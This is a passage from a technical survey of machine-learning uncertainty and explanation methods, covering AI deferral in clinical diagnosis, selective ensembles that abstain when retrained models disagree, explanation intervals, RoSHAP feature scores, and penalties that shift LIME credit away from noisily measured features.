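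| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| False alarms, where the disease was absent | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Missed diagnoses, where it was present | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 64% | 53% | 58% |

Hiding the wrong predictions restored most of the lost accuracy, but it changed the kind of errors clinicians made. Compared with working without AI, they raised fewer false alarms and missed more disease. The increase in missed diagnoses could be due to chance, but the 35% relative increase in missed treatments was statistically significant. A hospital that compared only overall accuracy would overlook this shift, which matters because a missed pneumonia may do more harm than an unnecessary course of antibiotics.

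Some clinicians may have read the deferral as a sign that the disease was absent, even though they had to pass a question on this point. The predictions that remained visible may also have drawn attention away from the hidden ones. Jabbour and colleagues' third suggestion is that clinicians found the deferred cases harder and switched to slower, more analytical thinking, which some research links to more diagnostic errors. This is almost the opposite of Bondi and colleagues' explanation that extra concentration helped. The recorded times cannot settle the matter because they cover the whole survey, including the patients seen without AI. The median was 20 minutes with hidden predictions and 19 without.

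Clinicians' reliance on the wrong predictions varied with their professional training. Accuracy fell from 72% to 51% among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and from 65% to 59% among physicians. Hiding the predictions raised accuracy to 66% in the first group and 63% among physicians.

The experiment probably overstates the benefit of withholding. The researchers knew the right answers when they chose which predictions to hide, and a yes-or-no prediction that is right 10% of the time is far more misleading than a coin flip. A real uncertainty estimate would mostly hide predictions that are right about half the time or more.

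### Reading times in routine screening

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) examines a system that gives only confident predictions. The study covered 461,818 women in the German breast cancer screening programme, where two radiologists read each examination. The software tagged 57% of examinations as normal, marked 1.5% as highly suspicious, and gave no prediction for the rest.

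Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal, 30 seconds on those without a prediction and 99 seconds on those tagged suspicious. The software could not record times for radiologists who worked without it, so it is impossible to tell whether the missing prediction slowed radiologists down. The differences may reflect how hard the images were.

With the software, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled about as many women for further tests. The radiologists chose when to use it, often for the examinations tagged normal, so the researchers had to correct for this statistically. The study supports the system as a whole, but it does not show that hiding the uncertain predictions was better than displaying them, because no group of radiologists saw them.

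### Effects on other cases

Deferral also changes the mix of cases a person sees. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, trained three deferral methods on chest X-rays in which one class made up 3% of the training images. When the methods deferred 10% of all cases, they deferred between 38% and 48% of that class.

They then asked 226 people to classify 150 deferred images of galaxies as smooth or not. People who received mostly one class were less accurate on that class than people who received a more even mix, whichever class it was. This is probably because they expected a more even mix and began to doubt their judgement after many identical answers. An operator therefore cannot measure human error on a balanced sample and assume it will stay the same after deferral.

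Withholding can also affect how people treat the advice they still get. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 455 people made eight personal finance decisions with advice written by a language model. One group received advice every time. The other group read that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and then got the message "No advice available" on two decisions. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions.

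Among people who rated themselves as financial experts, 53.3% accepted the AI's final advice if it had sometimes abstained earlier, compared with 38.2% if it had always given advice. Among the others, 68.1% accepted the advice with earlier abstentions and 73.4% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The self-rated experts reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained. Wolczynski and colleagues think this explains the experts' higher acceptance, but they estimate that it accounts for only 2.3 of the 15.1 percentage points.

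The abstentions were random and all the advice was sound, so the experiment did not test uncertainty estimates or reliance on wrong advice. It does show that the formula for total error is incomplete. If a person makes the final decision even when the model answers, the errors on those cases depend on whether the person accepts the answer, and the model's abstentions on other cases can affect whether they do.

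### Hiding the guess or showing it

The main argument for hiding an uncertain guess is that people anchor on it, so their judgement shifts towards the guess even when it is wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, so the effect may be smaller for a guess that comes with a warning.

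Seeing an answer can also discourage people from abstaining. In an experiment with 876 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), those who saw AI advice suspended judgement less often. Their accuracy was 20 percentage points lower than without advice, or about 13 points when more was at stake.

However, an uncertain guess can still contain information. A model that is right on 65% of the deferred yes-or-no cases does better than a coin flip, and a person who gave its guess the proper weight would benefit from seeing it. For the people in the experiments, the gains and losses that Bondi and colleagues measured suggest that showing the guess would raise accuracy only if the model were right on more than 8.7/(5.1 + 8.7), or 63%, of the deferred pictures. It was right on 57.7% of them.

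The clinicians' results give a similar break-even point. Predictions that were 91% accurate raised their diagnostic accuracy from 80% to 85%, and predictions that were 10% accurate lowered it from 66% to 56%. If the effect changes linearly between those two points, predictions neither help nor hurt at about 64% accuracy. This estimate is rough because the two sets contained different diagnoses, and its close agreement with the earlier figure is probably partly luck. In the example of 1,000 cases, the model is right on 65% of the deferred cases, so showing its guesses would make little difference.

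These estimates are for guesses shown without a warning. In Bondi and colleagues' experiment, seeing only the model's guess lowered participants' accuracy to 42% on the pictures the model got wrong. Accuracy stayed close to 50% when participants also knew that the model had deferred. The warning removed most of the harm, but people still did best with the warning and no guess. The evidence from medicine is thin. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found one study in which showing the AI's certainty improved diagnoses, though clinicians did worse when the AI was highly certain.

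A system can also withhold its answer until the person has made a first judgement. The German screening software showed its warning only after a radiologist judged a suspicious examination normal. It showed 2,233 warnings, and radiologists changed their assessment in 1,077 of these cases, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. These were high-confidence warnings, so the result only indirectly supports showing uncertain guesses late.

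*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) gives the most direct comparison of hiding and showing an AI's estimates. Participants judged whether statements were true and could search the web. Under two of the policies tested, the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest. Accuracy was statistically indistinguishable whether or not people saw the AI's estimated probabilities for those remaining cases. An estimate near 50% adds little to what people already think. When people decided every case themselves, hiding the estimates made them significantly less accurate, because the confident estimates were hidden too.

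The AI in that experiment was GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. Agarwal and colleagues later used the same data on human accuracy to estimate the results with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. With the newer model, the best policy would still hand some cases to people, though far fewer, and would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide every case.

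## Keeping only what retrained models agree on

A random seed is the number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as a network's starting weights. Developers who retrain a model with another seed, or on slightly different data, often get one that is about as accurate but treats some cases differently. The seed can therefore affect whether a patient gets a diagnosis from a model or goes to a doctor. Researchers call such disagreement between similarly accurate models predictive multiplicity, or the Rashomon effect. One response is to train several models and keep only the predictions, or the parts of an explanation, on which they agree.

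### How often equally good models disagree

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,000 networks on five kinds of medical image. For each kind, they trained 50 copies of each of four network designs, changing only the random starting weights of the last layer between copies. The share of test images on which the 50 copies did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasounds.

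Confidence intervals for accuracy distinguished only two of the 1,000 networks from the best in their group, partly because the intervals are a weak test, especially for the ultrasounds, which had only 156 test images. A stricter test, which compares two networks image by image, found more differences. For one design on abdominal CT scans, only 12% of the other networks were indistinguishable from the best on the test images. But developers could not have reliably picked the best network in advance, because accuracy on the validation images poorly predicted accuracy on the test images.

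More accurate networks tend to disagree less, because two networks that are both right must agree. On retinal scans, a larger network design raised accuracy from 86.7% to 91.1%, and the share of images on which all copies agreed rose by 9.9 percentage points. On chest X-rays, where the larger design was no more accurate, agreement hardly changed.

*Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) argues that the remaining disagreement matters because conflicting predictions leave it unclear which action to take, and because a decision that depends on an arbitrary choice of model may be unfair. For example, a loan applicant could reasonably object to being rejected if a model retrained with a different random seed would have approved them.

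### Abstaining when the vote is close

*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2022) proposes a selective ensemble, which answers only when enough retrained models agree. Developers train several models with different random seeds, or with one training example left out each time. Each model votes for a class, and a statistical test compares the two classes with the most votes. The ensemble abstains if the winner's lead could easily be due to chance.

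The test asks how often a vote at least this lopsided would occur if the two classes were equally popular among all the models that the training procedure could produce. With k votes for the runner-up and n votes for the two classes together, this probability is

p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, k)] / 2ⁿ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j models out of n. The ensemble answers if p is at most a chosen level α, which is usually 0.05.

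For ten models and two classes, a vote of 9 to 1 gives 2 × (1 + 10)/1,024, or about 0.02, so the ensemble answers. A vote of 8 to 2 gives 2 × (1 + 10 + 45)/1,024, or about 0.11, so it abstains.

| Vote | p | Result at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 0.06 | abstain |
| 8 to 2 | 0.11 | abstain |
| 9 to 1 | 0.02 | answer |
| 10 to 0 | 0.002 | answer |
| 14 to 6 | 0.12 | abstain |
| 15 to 5 | 0.04 | answer |

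An ensemble of five models always abstains because even a unanimous vote is not enough evidence. The required majority falls as models are added, from 90% with ten to 75% with twenty.

This test is meant to catch answers that would change if the model were retrained, so a confidence threshold, which is meant to catch wrong answers, would not replace it. Black and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a model's confidence may not reflect how consistently retrained models classify a case.

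### How far the ensemble removes the role of chance

The test comes with a guarantee about the mode prediction, the class that most models from the training procedure would choose. For any case, the ensemble has at most a probability of α of giving a different class. If it abstains on a share β of cases on average, two independently trained ensembles differ on at most

2(α + β)

of cases, counting it as a difference when one answers and the other abstains. With α = 0.05 and an abstention rate of 3%, the bound is 16%. It is loose because it assumes that the different ways of differing never overlap and that every case comes as close to a tied vote as possible.

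Black and colleagues tested the method on seven datasets about credit, income, medicine and clothing. They trained 500 models for each tabular dataset and 200 for each image dataset, then drew ensembles from these models at random. The table shows their results for models trained with different random seeds. The ensemble error rates are calculated from the published averages and cover only the cases where the ensemble made a prediction.

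| Dataset | Cases on which single models disagree | Abstention, 10 models | Abstention, 20 models | Error, single model | Error, 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 57.0% | 29.1% | 16.5% | 27.0% | 20.5% |
| Taiwanese credit | 8.2% | 3.9% | 2.3% | 18.0% | 17.1% |
| Adult income | 8.7% | 4.3% | 2.4% | 15.8% | 15.0% |
| Seizures | 6.0% | 2.6% | 1.4% | 2.7% | 1.9% |
| Warfarin doses | 9.8% | 5.0% | 3.1% | 31.4% | 30.9% |
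| Clothing images | 6.1% | 5.9% | 3.6% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| Colon tissue images | 3.7% | 3.2% | 1.9% | 7.3% | 6.1% |

No two selective ensembles gave conflicting answers on any test case. The abstract gives abstention rates "as low as 1.5%", and some rates in the detailed results are slightly lower. The ensembles abstained more often on German credit, which has only about a thousand records. Leaving out a single training example also changed predictions, on 26% of the German credit cases and 3% to 6% of cases in the other datasets. Selective ensembles again removed all conflicting answers.

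However, the count of conflicting answers excludes cases where one ensemble answers and the other abstains. Suppose 80% of all possible models would approve an applicant. An ensemble of ten answers if at least nine of its members agree, which happens about 38% of the time. Two such ensembles therefore differ on whether to answer about 47% of the time. With twenty models, they still differ about 31% of the time. The seed almost never turns an approval into a rejection, but it can determine whether the applicant gets an immediate answer or waits for a person's review.

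Black and colleagues expect a person to handle the withheld cases, and they warn that getting no answer may be worse for someone than getting an inconsistent one. They also checked whether abstention widened accuracy gaps between groups, as Jones and colleagues had found. Selective ensembles mostly kept those gaps within 1% of their original size, but did not close them.

An alternative is to reconcile the models so that fewer cases require abstaining. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) compares the models in pairs, finds the validation examples where their predictions differ by more than a set amount, and uses the known answers to correct those predictions.

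### Explanations change more than predictions

Two models can make the same predictions for different reasons. Many attribution methods for networks rely on gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in each feature. Black and colleagues prove that for almost any network that chooses between two classes, there is another that gives the same answer to every input but whose gradients are completely different, except very close to the boundary between the classes.

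The proof constructs the new network from any bounded function with the desired gradients. It adds a constant large enough to make the function positive wherever the original network chooses the first class, and subtracts a constant large enough to make it negative wherever the original network chooses the second. Constants do not affect the gradient, so the new network gives the same answers as the original but has the desired gradients.

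Ordinary training also produces such differences. Black and colleagues used gradients to list the five most important features for each case. On German credit, two models' lists for the same applicant shared only 1.4 features on average. Lists for two different applicants from the same model shared 1.0, so little of the information specific to an applicant would survive retraining. On Adult income, two models' lists for the same person shared 4.2 of the five features.

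Averaging attributions across an ensemble's members made them much more consistent. Agreement on the main measures roughly doubled on average and kept rising as the ensembles grew. Most of this gain came from averaging, which does not require abstention. Abstaining on unstable cases improved consistency markedly only where the ensemble abstained often, as on the German credit dataset.

### A set that should contain the best model's explanation

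An average still gives one number per feature and does not show how far that number may be from the truth. *But Are You Sure?* (Marx, Park and colleagues, 2023) instead constructs a set of explanations meant to contain, with, say, 95% probability, the explanation of the best possible model. That model is the one with the lowest expected loss on new data, and it is unknown.

They distinguish two reasons for explaining a model, and their sets are meant for the second. The first is to find out what a particular model relies on, as when a bank checks its credit model. The second is to learn about the subject of the data, as when a scientist trains a model on climate data to learn about the climate. The quirks of one trained model get in the way of this second purpose.

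One construction keeps every model whose training loss is close to the lowest. Suppose there is enough data that, with 95% probability, the training loss L̂ of every model in the chosen family is within ε of its expected loss L. Let f* be the best model and f̂ the one with the lowest training loss. Then

L̂(f*) ≤ L(f*) + ε ≤ L(f̂) + ε ≤ L̂(f̂) + 2ε.

The middle step holds because f*, the best model, has the lowest expected loss. Its training loss is therefore at most 2ε above the minimum, so it belongs to the set of all models within this limit. The explanations of these models form the explanation set.

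Nobody can list all these models, so the method searches for the extremes. It trains models to minimize a mixture of the loss and one feature's attribution, which pushes the attribution as low as possible, and then trains others to push it as high as possible. The lowest and highest attributions found among models within the loss limit become the ends of the interval. If the search misses a more extreme model, the interval is too narrow and the guarantee no longer holds.

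The other two constructions start from a prior, a probability distribution over models before seeing the data. If it is possible to sample from the exact posterior, the method explains many sampled models and keeps the central 95% of the values for each feature. If not, a conformal method estimates how wrong explanations usually are:

1. Draw a model from the prior and use it to generate new labels for the real inputs.
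2. Train a model on these labels, as if the process behind them were unknown.
3. Measure the distance between the explanations of the trained model and the one that generated the labels.
4. Repeat this 100 times and take the 96th smallest distance.

The set then contains every explanation within that distance of the real model's explanation. Mohri and Hashimoto use the same ranking argument for deleting claims, but with calibration answers instead of simulated datasets.

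Marx and colleagues tested the methods on simulated data with three features, two of which had a correlation of 0.99. They knew the true explanation because they had generated the data.

| Method | Intervals containing the true value | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Range across retrained models | 51% | 0.25 |
| All models with a low enough loss | 100% | 3.93 |
| Sampling from the posterior | 95% | 0.97 |
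| Conformal method | 96% | 1.05 |

The narrow intervals from retraining alone missed the true value about half the time. These models used ridge regression, which penalizes large weights and so tends to split the weight between two nearly identical features, even if only one of them affects the outcome. Every retrained model has the same error, so comparing the models doesn't reveal it.

The wider intervals also depend on assumptions. When Marx and colleagues gave the posterior method a prior with the wrong mean, only 75% of its intervals contained the true value. The conformal method still reached 99%, although its guarantee also assumes a correct prior. If the model family does not include the true relationship, the set describes the best model in that family rather than the process that generated the data. Even a correct interval does not show whether changing the feature would change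 the outcome.

### What may still be asserted

Suppose the interval for a feature's attribution runs from −0.1 to 0.4. In an explanation, we cannot claim that the feature raised the prediction or that it lowered it. We also cannot claim that the feature was irrelevant, because 0.4 is as compatible with the data as zero. We can still say that the attribution is probably no higher than 0.4, which may be enough to rule out a major influence.

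In their experiments on real data, Marx and colleagues measured each feature's importance by the average absolute value of its attributions. This average cannot be negative, so an interval that reaches zero means the best model might not use the feature at all. On a car fuel consumption dataset, engine displacement, horsepower and weight all had high importance with little uncertainty. On a protein dataset, the intervals allowed no useful conclusion about which features mattered more, although a standard ranking would still have ordered them.

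A report with many intervals needs the same correction as a search over many thresholds. If each of 20 features has a 95% interval, one interval should miss its feature's true value on average.

Two features can sometimes be ranked even when their intervals overlap. Suppose one model gives income a score of 0.5 and debt 0.4, while another gives them 0.3 and 0.2. The ranges overlap, but both models rank income higher. *Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) therefore checks each claim about the features directly against every sufficiently accurate model. It keeps a feature only if all these models agree on the sign of its attribution, and ranks one feature above another only if they all do. The result is a partial order, in which some pairs of features have no ranking.

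They illustrate this with five small networks trained on artificial data in which two features, x₁ and x₂, are equally important. Four networks rank x₂ higher and one ranks x₁ higher. Averaging the attributions or the ranks wrongly puts x₂ first. The network that ranks x₁ higher was the second most accurate of the five, so there was no good reason to discount its ranking. The partial order leaves x₁ and x₂ unranked relative to each other, places both above a third feature, and drops an irrelevant fourth feature because its attribution is positive in some networks and negative in others.

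Laberge and colleagues also explained house prices, using models whose error was at most $200 above the minimum. For the cheapest house, which sold for $52,000, these models predicted prices from $40,000 to $83,000. The most accurate model attributed part of the low price to the lack of a garage, but other models gave this attribution the opposite sign, so the explanation left it out. Low material quality and a very small first floor remained as the main reasons.

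Loosening the error limit admits more models, so it becomes harder for all of them to agree, and eventually almost no statement remains. Laberge and colleagues choose the limit by plotting how many statements remain at each value. Their method can check all models within the limit for additive models, kernel ridge regression and random forests, but not for neural networks.

### Ranking features by how steadily they matter

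Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, combine the results of many training runs into one score per feature, which avoids the need for unanimity. Each run draws a new sample from the data with replacement, so it contains about 63% of the original examples, some more than once. The method trains a model on this sample, computes SHAP values for the examples left out, and adds up their sizes for each feature. After many runs, every feature has a distribution of totals. Its score is

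RoSHAP = (1 − P₀) × m²/s,

where P₀ is the share of runs in which the total was zero, m is the median of the totals above zero, and s is the standard deviation of all the totals.

A feature that every run uses, with a median of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, scores 100/2 = 50. If the standard deviation is 5, it scores 20. If 40% of runs don't use a feature and the rest all give it a value of exactly 10, the zeros alone give it a standard deviation of 4.9, so it scores 0.6 × 100/4.9, or about 12. The formula therefore penalizes inactivity twice, once through P₀ and again through s.

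Xiang and colleagues simulated 600 examples with 1,000 features, only ten of which carried information about the class. They trained XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, and checked where the ten informative features appeared in each ranking.

| Ranking | Real features in the top 12 | Lowest rank of a real feature |
|---|---|---|
| RoSHAP, 1,000 runs | 8 | 85 |
| RoSHAP, 10 runs | 8 | 317 |
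| SHAP, single run | 5 | 670 |

The single SHAP run gave the most informative feature a score of zero and ranked it 669th. Both versions of RoSHAP ranked it first or second.

On real data, the gain was largest where examples were scarce. One dataset had 7,129 gene measurements for each of 72 leukaemia patients. Models trained on three different splits of the data all had perfect test scores, but their top three genes differed each time. A laboratory that followed up the top genes from a single run could waste expensive experiments. Models trained on the genes RoSHAP chose had high accuracy. All the selection methods did about equally well at classifying molecules from 166 measurements. RoSHAP was competitive at estimating a phone's position from the signals of 520 wireless access points.

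Those comparisons measured a model's accuracy when it used only the selected features. As with many studies in the survey by Löfström and colleagues, this is indirect evidence about explanations, because a model can often predict well from several different sets of features.

Xiang and colleagues also applied the method to photographs, with 50 training runs. For a picture of a ship, the patch with the highest attribution was on the water in one run and on the ship in another. The combined map highlighted mainly the ship. For a picture of a car that the model mistook for a bird, the combined map highlighted the sky. Such a map can show why a prediction deserves suspicion, but these are two selected examples.

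The main drawback is computing time. A thousand runs require training the model and calculating SHAP values a thousand times, while ten runs take about a hundredth of that time. Xiang and colleagues justify the smaller number by proving that if many examples each contribute a little, the totals approach a bell curve, which can be estimated from a few runs. This condition failed in the leukaemia data, where a few patients dominated the totals, so the researchers used 500 runs. Using only a few runs is therefore least reliable for small datasets, where a single run is also most likely to be misleading.

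### Choosing image regions with a cheaper substitute

Retraining a large vision model even ten times may be too expensive. In *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts*, Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan (2025) instead add random noise to the weights of one trained model, with more noise when an image looks unlike the training data. They measure how sharply the output responds in each layer across several noisy copies, and treat an unusual pattern as a sign of uncertainty.

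This estimate helps choose which regions of an image appear in the explanation. The method divides the image into regions and adds them one at a time, each time picking the region that most improves a combined score. The score rewards low uncertainty, little repetition, a match with the predicted class, and regions that matter together. An earlier method, SMDL, uses the same score with an ordinary confidence estimate, so comparing the two methods isolates the effect of the new estimate fairly well.

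The tests measured insertion and deletion scores. Insertion adds the chosen regions to an empty image in order of importance and averages the predicted class's probability along the way, so higher is better. Deletion removes them from the full image, so lower is better. The table shows results for a bird classifier with one way of dividing the images into regions.

| Test images | Insertion, SMDL | Insertion, new method | Deletion, SMDL | Deletion, new method |
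|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same bird dataset | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| Another bird dataset | 0.523 | 0.556 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| Objects other than animals | 0.311 | 0.349 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Distorted bird images | 0.368 | 0.380 | 0.018 | 0.017 |

Insertion scores improved by 3% to 12% on the shifted images but stayed far below those on familiar ones. Some of this gap comes from the model's lower confidence, which reduces its probabilities whichever regions are visible, and has little to do with the explanations. It is also unclear what a good explanation would be for objects outside the model's classes. A bird classifier has no correct class for a sweet pepper, so at best the explanation shows which parts of the pepper led to a meaningless answer.

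For a model that locates objects in pictures, insertion improved in all eight comparisons, but deletion worsened in seven. With one way of dividing ordinary photographs, insertion improved from 0.351 to 0.373, while deletion worsened from 0.073 to 0.126. The chosen regions were enough to support the prediction, but removing them left more evidence in the rest of the image. Identifying what the model depends on requires good scores on both measures.

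Like random dropout, noisy copies are only variations on one solution, so they are also a weaker check than retraining.

### When all the models are wrong

All these methods except the wider intervals of Marx and colleagues treat agreement or stability among a set of models as a sign of reliability. Models trained on the same data can share a mistake, and retraining them will then only repeat it. Black and colleagues acknowledge that training may lead most models to the same wrong class. In their Warfarin results, the 20-model ensembles never disagreed with one another, but 30.9% of their answers were still wrong, compared with 31.4% for a single model.

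Lockfisch and colleagues found a similar problem when they let ensembles of two, five or ten networks answer only if all members agreed. This generally made the remaining answers more accurate, but the networks consistently misclassified some chest X-rays. The X-rays came from CheXpert, so the networks may all have learned the chest-tube cue that Jones and colleagues studied.

Adding more models helps only up to a point. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) describes a method that sends a case to a person if an ensemble's prediction is close to the decision boundary or changes when the model's internal representation of the input is slightly altered. In tests on language models that judge whether two sentences have the same meaning, about 40% of the errors escaped review with a single model, 25% with three and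 15% with a hundred. The results largely stopped improving beyond about ten models. The hundred-model ensemble's remaining errors were stable, so a developer with a larger budget would probably gain more from different training data than from retraining with more seeds.

### Features that only some good models use

Requiring agreement can also remove real features. In the simulation by Xiang and colleagues, one of the ten real features contributed in 63% of the runs but ranked 85th, and another contributed in 72% but ranked 53rd. By design, both carried more information than the feature that ranked 12th. They probably ranked low because all 1,000 runs resampled the same 600 examples, in which these two features happened to look weak. Resampling shows how much a result varies within a dataset, but it cannot correct for a dataset that is unrepresentative by chance.

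Correlated features are the most likely to drop out of the explanation. Suppose income and monthly spending carry nearly the same information, and half of the good models use one while half use the other. Every model relies on the applicant's finances, but neither feature has a consistent role, so the explanation may omit both. Laberge and colleagues avoided this in their house-price example by keeping only one feature from each strongly correlated pair before training. That makes the explanation more stable, but whoever chooses the feature to keep also decides which one the explanation can mention.

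Whether such a loss matters depends on what the explanation is for. A scientist looking for genes to test may accept missing a few in exchange for fewer false leads. A rejected loan applicant needs to know what the bank's own model relied on. If that model counted the lack of a garage against the applicant, an explanation that omits it because other models disagree is stable but unfaithful. The bank can avoid this conflict by deploying the whole ensemble and averaging its predictions. Averaging the members' SHAP attributions then gives exactly the combined model's attributions, so the explanation describes the system that made the decision. Dropping the disputed features from this explanation would make it unfaithful again.

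## Shifting explanations away from uncertain measurements

Retraining a model shows how much an explanation depends on chance, but it cannot correct a bad measurement. If a sensor misreads a wine's acidity, every retrained model receives the same wrong value, and any explanation that gives acidity much credit depends on that value. *Show or Suppress?* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2021) examines two ways of dealing with this problem. An explanation tool can show how uncertain each feature's score is, or suppress the scores of uncertain features and shift the credit to others.

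The uncertainty estimate here applies to a single input feature rather than the whole prediction. It could be the typical error of the instrument that measured that feature.

### A penalty on uncertain features

Wang, Zhang and Lim add a penalty to the quantity that LIME minimizes when it fits its linear formula to the model's outputs on samples around an input. Leaving out LIME's limit on the number of features, the tool chooses the weights w that minimize

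Σ π(z) [f(z) − w·z]² + λ‖u ∘ w‖².

In the first part, f(z) is the model's output for the sample z, w·z is the formula's output, and π(z) is larger for samples closer to the input. In the second part, u lists the uncertainty of each feature, and ∘ multiplies u and w feature by feature, so the penalty is λ(u₁²w₁² + u₂²w₂² + …). A feature measured exactly adds nothing to the penalty, and setting λ = 0 gives ordinary LIME.

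A natural penalty is the product of a feature's uncertainty, u, and its weight, w. In a linear formula, a measurement error of size u changes the feature's contribution by u × w, so the penalty is largest for features whose contributions are least certain.

Suppose a model's output is 2x₁ + x₂, where both features are standardized to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The instrument for x₁ has a typical error of 0.8, and x₂ is exact. With λ = 1, the penalty is 0.64w₁². If the samples have a correlation of ρ between the two features and all count equally, the average squared gap between the model and the formula is

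(w₁ − 2)² + (w₂ − 1)² + 2ρ(w₁ − 2)(w₂ − 1).

Adding the penalty and setting both derivatives to zero gives

w₁ = 2(1 − ρ²)/(1 − ρ² + 0.64) and w₂ = 1 + ρ(2 − w₁).

| Correlation | Weight of x₁ (originally 2) | Weight of x₂ (originally 1) | Variance in the model's output that the formula misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 25% |
| 0 | 1.22 | 1 | 12% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1.6 | 9% |
| 0.9 | 0.46 | 2.39 | 5% |

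At a correlation of 0.6, when x₁ loses one unit of weight, x₂ gains 0.6, because x₂ can substitute for x₁ to that extent. At zero correlation, x₂ contains no information about x₁, so its weight stays at 1 while the penalty still shrinks the weight of x₁. With a negative correlation, x₂ loses weight too.

### Which correlation counts

LIME fits its formula only to the samples it generates, so only the correlation among those samples matters. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) describes how standard LIME for tabular data draws each feature separately. Two features that are closely related in reality are then nearly uncorrelated in the samples. Adding the penalty to such a tool would mostly shrink the uncertain feature's score and move little credit to other features, as in the zero row.

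Sampling features separately also produces unrealistic inputs. The radius and perimeter of breast tumours have a correlation of about 0.998. When Burger varied them independently, 66% of the samples looked unusual compared with real tumours. Sampling that preserved the correlation reduced this to 12%. A developer who wants credit to move to related features should therefore preserve the relationships between features when sampling.

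In the table, the formula fits the model best where it changes the explanation most. At a correlation of 0.9, it reproduces 95% of the variance in the model's output but reverses the order of the two features. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that the formula attributes the output to the right feature.

Burger found a milder version of this with a real model. For 250 people in the Adult income data, Burger fitted LIME's formula to similar real records, then shuffled each feature's values to break the relationships between features. The most important feature changed in 20% of the explanations, compared with 8% for a new sample of intact records. Shuffling barely changed the squared error on other real records, which went from 0.00642 to 0.00656. With LIME's own sampling, the most important feature changed in 90% of the explanations and the error rose to 0.0172, but that sampling also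 differs in other ways.

### How much suppression is best

Wang, Zhang and Lim tested the penalty in a simulation with a public dataset of chemical measurements and tasters' ratings of red wines. They measured the expected faithfulness distance, which is how far an explanation's output is from the model's, taking measurement uncertainty into account. Noise in the measurements increases this distance. They conclude from the simulation and their user studies that moderate suppression helps.

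The two-feature example shows why a moderate amount can be best under such a measure. Compare the model's output for the true value of x₁ with the formula's output for a noisy reading. The expected squared distance is the gap between the two formulas plus u₁²w₁² from the noise. At a correlation of 0.6, different strengths of the penalty give these results:

| λ | Weights | Gap from the model | Added by noise | Total |
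|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 and 1 | 0 | 2.56 | 2.56 |
| 0.25 | 1.6 and 1.24 | 0.10 | 1.64 | 1.74 |
| 1 | 1 and 1.6 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| 4 | 0.4 and 1.96 | 1.64 | 0.10 | 1.74 |
| x₁ removed | 0 and 2.2 | 2.56 | 0 | 2.56 |

The minimum is at λ = 1 because the penalized objective then equals this distance. Removing the uncertain feature completely is no better here than leaving the explanation unchanged.

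However, this calculation gives the noisy reading only to the explanation, whereas in practice the model receives it too. If both use it, the original weights reproduce the model's output exactly, however large the error, and any suppression makes the match worse. The first comparison measures how well the explanation recovers the output the model would have given for the wine's true values. The second measures how well it matches the output the model gave for the noisy reading, which is the usual meaning of faithfulness. A tool that does well on the first comparison can still do badly on the second.

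### Penalizing the predictor

Wang, Zhang and Lim also describe a variant that applies the penalty while developers train the predictor, the model that makes the decision. In outline, training then minimizes

Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ Σ ‖uᵢ ∘ wᵢ‖²,

where wᵢ are the weights that explain the model f near the training example xᵢ. Like other training penalties for explanations, this one changes what the model relies on.

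The same arithmetic applies if the predictor is itself a linear formula. With a correlation of 0.6, training changes its weights from 2 and 1 to 1 and 1.6. A reading of x₁ that is 0.8 too high now shifts the prediction by 0.8 instead of 1.6, and an explanation with weights of 1 and 1.6 is accurate. The predictor's expected squared error falls from 2.56 to 1.28 on noisy readings, but rises from 0 to 0.64 on exact ones.

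The penalty is most useful when the training data are cleaner than the readings the model will get later. A linear model trained on data with the same noise as those readings learns the weights 1 and 1.6 without any penalty, because relying heavily on a noisy feature already increases its training error. Adding the penalty would then make the model rely too little on x₁.

A company that buys its model from someone else may be unable to retrain it, and one whose model has already passed a review may not want to. Penalizing only the explainer avoids retraining but leaves the predictor unchanged. The model still has weights of 2 and 1, while the user sees 1 and 1.6, so the explanation understates how sensitive the model is to errors in x₁. If the reading of x₁ is 0.8 too high, the explanation implies that the output is 0.8 too high, when it is actually 1.6 too high.

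The difference can even make the explanation contradict the prediction. If a positive output means a good wine, and x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the model outputs 2 − 1 = 1 and predicts a good wine. The contributions in the suppressed explanation are 1 and −1.6, which add up to −0.6 and suggest a bad one. This can happen when two features that usually agree point in different directions. A bad reading can cause such a disagreement, so the explanation may be most misleading when the measurement is wrong.

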